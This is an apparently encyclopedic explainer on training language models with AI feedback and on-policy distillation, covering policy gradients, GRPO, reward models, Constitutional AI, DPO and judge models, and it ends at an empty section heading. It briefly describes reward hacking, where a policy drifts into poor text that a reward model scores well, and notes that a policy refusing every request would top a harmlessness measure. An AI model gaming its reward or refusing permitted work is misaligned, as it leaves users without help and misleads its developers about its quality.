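# AI feedback and on-policy distillation in the training of language models

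## How a language model is trained on its own answers

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first learns language and general knowledge through pretraining on a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, such as whether it answers a question or just continues the text.

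In some forms of post-training, the model learns by imitating answers from elsewhere, while in others it writes its own answers and a second model provides feedback. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and on-policy distillation are both of the latter kind. In RLAIF, each finished answer gets a score based on another model's judgements, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In on-policy distillation, the second model, called the teacher, assesses every token written by the model in training, called the student. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers have used newer forms of distillation.

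### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

The next token depends on the prefix, which is the prompt together with every token of the answer so far. Given the prompt "What is 7 times 8?", a model might put a probability of 0.7 on "56", 0.2 on "The" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. If it picks "The", that token joins the prefix and the model computes a new set of probabilities. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

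$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of answer tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The formulas below for supervised fine-tuning and the policy gradient both use sums of this kind.

The symbol π stands for the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2024 study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, applies this definition to a language model by treating the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

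A rollout is a complete answer that the policy produces during training by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities. The sampling is random, so the same prompt yields different rollouts. Developers want this variety because training can only select among answers the policy produces. Lee and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.9 to encourage exploration. Training is called on-policy when the current policy wrote the text it uses, and off-policy when the text comes from any other source.

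### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest form of post-training is off-policy. In supervised fine-tuning a developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The training loss, the quantity that the procedure pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token of the example:

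$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The least likely tokens therefore get the largest corrections.

In this training, every prefix the model continues comes from an example by a good author. When the model later continues its own text, an early mistake can lead to more mistakes.

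### Reinforcement learning: raising and lowering the probability of tokens

Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The policy writes a rollout, a reward source scores it, and the algorithm then makes the tokens of that rollout more or less likely. Lambert builds the algorithms used on language models from one expression, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

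*J* is the average reward, which training is meant to increase, and the expectation is an average over the policy's own rollouts. The factor $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make token $y_t$ more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better than average the result was. Training raises the token's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

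As a toy example, suppose a policy gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples the third. With an advantage of +1 and a step size of 0.1, one update applied directly to the scores that determine these probabilities raises the third token's probability from 0.20 to 0.22 and lowers the other two. With an advantage of −1, the third token's probability falls to 0.18 instead. A real update changes weights that all the model's predictions share, so it also shifts probabilities at other prefixes.

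Supervised fine-tuning fits the same expression. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes several training methods in one common form and compares the number that multiplies each token's gradient. For supervised fine-tuning that number is always 1, so every token in the example counts as equally good, and a token's probability is pushed down only when the probabilities of competing tokens rise.

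Training uses an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward, instead of the reward itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the raw reward never pushes down the probability of a sampled token, even in a poor answer, and the policy improves only because good answers get a bigger push up. Subtracting the average reward makes the advantage negative for worse-than-average answers, so their tokens are pushed down. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It only reduces the noise, which is considerable when each update uses few rollouts.

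In the set-up of Lee and colleagues, the last token receives the reward and all earlier tokens receive zero. The algorithm then has to assign credit to each token. To do this, some algorithms train a value model, a second network that predicts from each prefix how well the answer will turn out. Without a value model, every token of the answer gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake halfway through that is later corrected, training then reinforces the mistake along with the rest. Only training on many rollouts fixes this, because the mistake appears more often in answers that fail.

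### GRPO: comparing answers to the same question

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on language models, trains a value model. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so it costs a great deal of memory, and it is hard to make accurate at each token when the only reward comes at the end. DeepSeek's researchers introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* to do without it. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

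$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A program can score answers to a mathematics problem by comparing each final result with the known solution, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token's advantage is its answer's reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so every token of the right answer gets +1.73 and every token of the three wrong answers gets −0.58. If two answers are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

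Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. In a group of 64 answers with one success, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so dividing by it multiplies the differences by about eight. With 32 successes it is 0.5, so dividing only doubles them. The division therefore gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Lambert reports a 2025 proposal, known as Dr. GRPO, to drop the division for this reason. He adds that dropping it has a drawback, because a hard question with one success among many failures may be just the kind worth learning from.

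GRPO keeps a safeguard from PPO. When an algorithm takes several update steps on one batch of rollouts, the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the token's current probability and its probability at the time of writing, and it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

When ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by a fifth. The ratio of new to old probability starts at 1 for each batch, so clipping has no effect on the first step. Lambert says one to four steps per batch are common.

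DeepSeek's researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 of its own answers to each of about 144,000 questions, scored by a trained reward model. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also found that after training, the most common answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the samples was right did not rise. In that early experiment, reinforcement learning seems mostly to have made the model more consistent in giving correct answers it could already produce.

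### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A program can check arithmetic, but it cannot grade a summary or a piece of advice. People find it hard to score such texts consistently one at a time, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. It starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a later method that keeps almost all of RLHF's structure.

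The first step is to collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. OpenAI built one such collection of 92,000 pairs from summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues reused it.

The second step fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a changed output, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number *r*. The most common kind uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

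$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Suppose the reward model puts an answer two points ahead. If the person chose that answer, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss, and if they chose the other, it adds 2.13. Only differences enter the formula. Adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. GRPO suits such scores well, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant.

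In the third step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the average score. A reward model is only an approximation of human preferences, however, and it learned from a limited range of texts. A policy free to go anywhere can drift into odd or poor writing that happens to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance*, writes the full objective as

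$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts *x* from a dataset *D* and answers *y* from the policy. The second is a coefficient β, set by the developer, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, the algorithm estimates the divergence from the rollouts by taking the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's. With β at 0.05, an answer that the policy is twenty times as likely to write as the reference model is loses 0.15 points of reward. Lee and colleagues also set β to 0.05 and multiply the divergence by it, but they multiply the reward by 1 − β.

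PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many implementations now leave it out. Lambert observes that developers who train reasoning on checkable problems often switch it off, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, has no such term in its objective. A plausible reason is that a program comparing final answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. That reason does not apply to RLAIF, where the score comes from a model.

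### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetrical, and in distillation the choice of direction affects what the student becomes. Let *q* be the teacher's probabilities for the next token at some prefix and *p* the student's. The forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, and the reverse KL over the student's:

$$\text{forward: } D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

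Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the student cannot match the teacher exactly, as is usual when a small model learns from a large one, minimizing one leads to a different student than minimizing the other.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens the probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Under the teacher's distribution, the first two are equally good and the third is nearly always wrong. One student spreads its probability evenly, and another concentrates its probability on the first token. The results below use natural logarithms.

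| Student | Probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Concentrated | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.24 |

The spread student is much closer to the teacher by forward KL, but the concentrated student is closer by reverse KL. The individual terms explain the reversal. The spread student writes the bad third token a third of the time, which adds 0.94 to its reverse KL. Small negative terms from the other two tokens bring the total down to 0.68. The third token has little effect on the forward KL because the teacher almost never writes it. The concentrated student almost never writes the second token, which the teacher writes half the time. This adds 1.57 to its forward KL but has little effect on its reverse KL, because reverse KL weights each token by how often the student writes it.

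Forward KL penalises a student for leaving out what the teacher does, while reverse KL penalises it for doing what the teacher would not. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company that sells model training as a service, describes reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning that the student settles on one of the teacher's behaviours instead of spreading its probability over several worse options. The example only partly supports this, because the concentrated student's reverse KL is just 0.10 lower than the spread student's. A student that put all its probability on the first token would have a reverse KL of 0.71, slightly higher than the spread student's.

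The direction of the KL divergence depends largely on whether the teacher or the student generates the training text. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed teacher's answers amounts to minimising the forward KL, because the average is over tokens the teacher generated. On-policy distillation uses tokens generated by the student and normally minimises the reverse KL at each prefix the student reaches. It scores each token in the rollout by the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.

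The penalised objective of RLHF turns out to be a reverse KL as well. Define a target distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves $-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that does not depend on the policy. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as moving the policy towards $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted in favour of high-reward answers. Lambert points out that this equivalence fails for training that omits the penalty. Where it holds, RLAIF and on-policy distillation both use the policy's own rollouts to move it towards a target distribution. The teacher's probabilities give the distillation target directly, token by token, whereas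 the RLAIF target is only implicit and the policy receives one number about it per answer.

That number may come from a reward model trained on an AI's comparisons, or from a judge model, a language model that assesses the answers during training. Some methods are intermediate, such as the version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* that scores each step of a solution. The standard forms compare as follows.

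| Method | Who writes the text | Who scores it | Scores for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | Nobody; training treats every token as correct | None, but 500 tokens to imitate |
| RLAIF | The policy | A reward model trained on AI preference labels, or a judge model | 1, for the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher, through its token probabilities | 500, one for each token |

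## AI preference labels and the reward models trained on them

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and the loss is the same whether a human or a language model chooses. In RLAIF, a language model chooses instead of a human annotator. The term comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes training an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm.

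### Constitutional AI

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it assists with nearly any request. Anthropic's researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. After each answer, the researchers told the model first to criticise what it had written and then to rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model's critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its revised answer advises against it.

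Each pair of instructions expresses a written principle, and the list of principles is the "constitution". The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage, drew one at random for each revision and ran four rounds per prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

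The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate model reads the conversation, a principle and both answers, marked (A) and (B). The principle is again drawn at random from 16, which gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout. One of the 16 is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labelling model's input ends with "The answer is:", and the label comes from the probabilities the model gives to (A) and (B), rescaled to sum to one.

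The reward model in *Constitutional AI* learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, which *Constitutional AI* says were chosen in an ad hoc way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that such principles are specific enough to carry some of the designers' own preferences, whereas a bare instruction to avoid harm carries almost none. Constitutional AI therefore shifts influence from the many people who would otherwise label answers to the few who write the principles.

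The labels were probabilities, not verdicts. If the labelling model gives answer A a probability of *t*, the reward model's loss on the pair becomes

$$L = -t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-d), \qquad d = r_A - r_B$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = t$. The best lead is 0.41 points for a label of 0.6 and 1.39 for a label of 0.8, while for a hard label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when the model put 80% on an option, it was right about 80% of the time.

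Asking the labelling model to reason before answering made it more accurate but less well calibrated. The written reasoning usually ended by naming one option, so the model then gave that option a probability close to 100% and the other a probability close to 0%. The researchers clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%, which by the formula above limits the target score difference for any pair to 0.41 points. Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

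Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, and it almost never gave evasive refusals. However, the comparison was uneven because the workers who produced the human labels had different instructions from those in the final test. The labels came from an earlier project in which workers picked the more harmless answer, a rule that favours canned refusals. Workers in the final test were told to prefer refusals that included an explanation. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the new instructions rather than the source of the labels. Still, a developer can change a written principle and rerun the labelling model, whereas changing the instructions for workers means paying for new labels.

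### Labelling a pair with token probabilities

*Constitutional AI* mixed human and AI labels, so it could not show whether one kind can replace the other. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on human choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model that they used. The policy and both reward models started from the smallest, PaLM 2 XS.

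Their labelling prompt starts by describing the task, sometimes followed by worked examples. It then gives the Reddit post and two candidate summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". The next token should be "1" or "2", and the label consists of the probabilities of these two tokens, rescaled to sum to one. In the variant that worked best for summaries, the model first writes an explanation of which summary is better, and the program adds it to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

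The order of the candidates affects the label. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. Labeling every pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities corrects for this bias. For example, if the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the averaged label is 0.6, a weak preference for A. If the model's choice depends only on position, the average is close to 0.5, and training on the pair only pushes the reward model to score the two summaries alike.

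PaLM 2 L's labels matched the human choice in 78.0% of summary pairs with the best prompt and 76.1% with the plainest. Examples in the prompt did not help on summaries, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 explanations sampled at a temperature of 1 also lowered it, to 72.8%. Model size mattered more than prompt wording, as the middle-sized version reached 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. OpenAI's researchers estimated that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the pairs in this dataset. That comparison probably makes the AI labels look better than they are, because the test used only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident.

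### Why fitting the reward model is a form of distillation

Lee and colleagues remark in passing that training a reward model on AI labels can be viewed as distillation. The mathematics bears this out. Let *q* be the labelling model's probabilities for the two candidates and *p* the probabilities that follow from the reward model's scores. The loss is the cross-entropy between them, which Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, splits into two parts:

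$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first part of the loss, the entropy of the label, depends only on the labelling model, so training can reduce only the second part. The second part is the forward KL divergence from the teacher to the student, which here are the labelling model and the reward model, not the policy. Distillation on a teacher's texts also minimises forward KL, but over a whole vocabulary instead of two possible outcomes. With a label of 0.6, a reward model that also gives 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, all of it from the first part. One that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.98, and the extra 0.31 is the divergence.

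A reward model trained perfectly on AI labels would reproduce the labelling model's judgements, including its mistakes. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than the one trained on human labels: 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness and 69.7% against 72.1% on harmlessness. However, these accuracies were a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policies. On summaries, the reward model was 77.9% accurate with labels from the plainest prompt and 74.2% accurate with labels from the best prompt, but human evaluators preferred the best-prompt policy's summaries 59% of the time.

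Training a separate reward model saves computation because the large model labels each pair only once, and a much smaller network scores answers during reinforcement learning. But the reward model is trained on the initial policy's answers and may score answers less accurately as the policy changes. This is one reason to have a judge model score answers directly during training.

### How the policies compared

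Three independent raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers. They ranked the answers for summaries and helpful dialogue, and marked each answer as harmless or harmful for harmlessness. Both trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning. Because people tend to favour longer summaries, the researchers also estimated what the results would have been at equal length.

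| Measure | Result | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
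| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |

The small differences between AI and human labels on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. AI labels had a statistically significant lead on harmlessness, but that measure needs to be read alongside a measure of helpfulness because a policy that refused every request would score 100% on it. Length explains about half of the gain on summaries and little of the gain on helpfulness.

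When PaLM 2 XS labelled the training data for a policy of its own size, evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. This is surprising because the labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. A likely explanation is that many of its mistakes depended on the order of the candidates, and averaging over both orders turned them into weak labels instead of wrong ones.

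Lee and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, an AI label cost $0.06, including the cost of showing the model each pair of responses in both orders, and a human label cost $0.67. They left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model. Combining the two kinds of label did not help. The policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

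These experiments used a single family of models, and the summaries were at most 128 tokens long. On a fourth dataset, of preferences collected at Stanford, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers corrected for length. The results are good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for short, familiar tasks, but they provide little evidence about long answers or work the labelling model cannot do itself.

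### Noise, bias and the remaining use of human labels

Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as low in noise and high in bias. More data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. A reward model trained on 100,000 pairs can still learn what annotators prefer overall, even if they make random mistakes on a quarter of the pairs. But if a labelling model always picks the longer of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and another 100,000 labels from the same labelling model won't correct this.

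*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference, for a given pair, between the probability that the AI prefers the first answer and the probability that people do. This definition is stricter than the agreement rates above, which measure only how often the AI and people prefer the same answer. If 60% of people prefer the first answer and the AI prefers it with 95% probability, they agree on the better answer, but a reward model trained on the AI label would score that answer 2.9 points higher than the other, whereas the human split implies a difference of 0.4.

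The form of the question also affects how often AI labels agree with human ones. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared labels from several models with human choices on about 1,000 test examples. When asked to pick one of two answers, Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people on 72.8% of summaries, 68.1% of helpfulness pairs and 60.3% of harmlessness pairs. When it scored each answer separately, it agreed on 79.3%, 74.3% and 81.6%. Some of this gap may come from how the study handled answer order. It averaged the agreement rates from the two orders rather than the model's probabilities, so whenever the model picked the same position both times, it counted as right in one order and wrong in the other.

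A developer can also use human annotators only where the AI labels are likely to be wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose model labels every pair, a reward model trained on those labels picks out the pairs that look mislabelled, and people correct them. The paper claims to match the quality of fully human annotation while saving most of the human work. Lambert reports that the best results on broader evaluations, including reasoning, have come from sending hard pairs to people and the rest to a model.

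*RightDiff* (2026) uses an AI to add reasons to existing preference labels, which also serve as a check on its verdicts. A large Qwen model compares two answers, writes criteria for the prompt without seeing the answers, applies the criteria to each answer and gives a verdict. If the verdict contradicts the dataset's label, the pipeline discards the case rather than changing the label. It also discards the case if a quotation does not appear word for word in the answers.

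Lambert (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. He writes that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Academic comparisons mostly find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, and no published study explains why the laboratories see it differently. Human data may allow finer control of a finished product, which the usual benchmarks would not measure.

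### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now use preference labels without training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the target distribution $\pi^*$ of RLHF's penalised objective, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving its formula for the reward, with the policy in place of $\pi^*$, gives

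$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

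Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. With β at 0.05, a lead of one point requires the two log ratios to differ by 20. If both answers have 200 tokens, the log ratios differ by that much when each token of the chosen answer becomes about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 5% less.

In DPO, the AI label determines which answer is the preferred $y_w$ and which is the rejected $y_l$. Standard DPO is off-policy because the policy generates no answers during training, and the answers may come from any model. It is stable, takes little compute, and needs only a fixed dataset of labelled pairs. Lambert credits UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset with AI labels, with starting DPO's wide adoption.

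### Whether the labels or the fine-tuning data deserve the credit

Many open models of that period were trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether the second step only made up for the weaker model used in the first.

The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, to train several open models with AI feedback or with supervised fine-tuning alone. For AI feedback, a model was first fine-tuned on answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on the other 90%. GPT-4 or Claude labelled each preference pair by choosing between an answer from the model that had supplied the fine-tuning data and one from the fine-tuned student. Supervised fine-tuning alone used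 answers to all the prompts. The score was the share of 805 test instructions on which the labelling model preferred the student's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

For models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, AI feedback raised this win rate by more than ten points, except for Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But supervised fine-tuning alone, on GPT-4's answers, matched or beat the whole AI-feedback procedure for every model. The preference step added little or nothing when GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning answers and labelled the pairs. The same was true when Claude did both. On Mistral 7B, PPO with a learned reward model gained at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO, though Sharma and colleagues attributed PPO's smaller gain to a limited computing budget.

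A toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by quality, illustrates one explanation. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers brings the student close to the teacher's level. Training on 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, even perfectly labelled, improves the student much less, because the pairs contain hardly any very good answers to reinforce. Conditions in the actual experiments were more favourable to AI feedback, since every pair included an answer from the teacher.

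The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons when trained on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% when trained on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with preferences over its own answers, and switching to Mistral's better answers raised this only to 47.6%.

A weakness of the study is that GPT-4 wrote the answers, labelled the pairs and judged the results. Lambert cites other research finding that language models favour their own writing, and a student that imitates GPT-4 may benefit from this bias more than one that learned only from GPT-4's choices. No human evaluators checked the ranking.

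Lee and colleagues' summarization results partly fit the critique. They fine-tuned their baseline on summaries by Reddit users. Those summaries were weak training text, since evaluators preferred RLAIF's summaries to them 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not report the obvious comparison with a model fine-tuned on PaLM 2 L's summaries. But a stronger labelling model is not always necessary. On helpfulness, a policy trained on scores that its own starting checkpoint gave directly to its answers still beat the baseline 66% of the time.

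### What makes a useful preference pair

Later work on DPO has found that the contrast between the two answers in a pair can matter more than their quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an attempt to improve an older set of AI-labelled pairs by having better models write the answers. This did not improve results, probably because the answers were all so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Once the developers selected pairs for contrast, GPT's labels produced significantly better results than the older data.

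*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that preference training can succeed even when the chosen answer is weak, as long as the rejected one is worse. Sharma and colleagues' toy problem does not allow for this, because its student can only reinforce sampled answers. A policy trained on weak pairs seems to learn how the better answer differs from the worse one, and to go further in that direction than the better answer does. This also makes it possible to build preference data without a judge, by taking the chosen answer from a larger model and the rejected answer from a smaller one. *Olmo 3* combines such pairs with GPT-labelled ones and finds that their benefits complement each other. Both kinds risk teaching the policy to write longer answers, since the chosen answer is more than 500 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs.

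Preference sets built from a single pair of models work less well than mixed sets. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on several preference sets and measured the average change over seven benchmarks. A mixed set designed for another small model, OLMo 2 1B, added 3.2 points, while the single-pair sets added between 0.2 and 1.3. Much of this lead came from an instruction-following test, on which the mixed set added 9.2 points. Without that test, the average gain was 2.2 points for the mixed set and 0.6 for the best single-pair set.

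## Judge models that score answers during training

A reward model learns what to reward from thousands of labelled pairs, so changing what it rewards requires new labels and another round of training. A judge model is a language model that reads the prompt, the policy's answer and written instructions describing what counts as good, then grades the answer. The developer can change what it rewards by rewriting those instructions. A judge can also reason in writing before it grades, whereas a standard reward model only outputs a number.

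### Direct RLAIF

In direct RLAIF, an off-the-shelf language model grades every rollout, with no separate reward model. Lee and colleagues introduced the method because a reward model trained on the initial policy's answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes, a problem they call staleness. A developer can also address staleness by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new answer pairs from the latest policy, but this is slow.

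For summaries, the judge's prompt asks for a score from 1, meaning awful, to 10, meaning perfect. The Reddit post and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:". The program then reads the probability of each of the ten grades as the next token, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and computes the average grade:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

The last step rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is $(s - 5.5)/4.5$.

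Suppose the judge gives a summary probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the grades 6, 7 and 8. The average grade is 7.1 and the reward is 0.36. A second summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same grades has an average of 6.8 and a reward of 0.29. The most likely grade is 7 for both summaries, so using only that grade would hide the difference.

Human evaluators preferred the direct RLAIF policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and its helpful answers 66% of the time. The judge was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the study. When the same model instead labelled pairs to train a reward model, the resulting policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, but evaluators preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to that policy's 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because it avoids staleness and loses nothing in distilling the judgements into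 a reward model. Another possible explanation is that PaLM 2 XS often chose between two summaries by their position, which it cannot do when grading one summary at a time.

Direct RLAIF takes more compute to run because the judge must read every rollout, and it takes the most when the judge reasons at length. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used four machines with eight GPUs each to train a policy and another four just to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

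### Grading answers singly or in pairs

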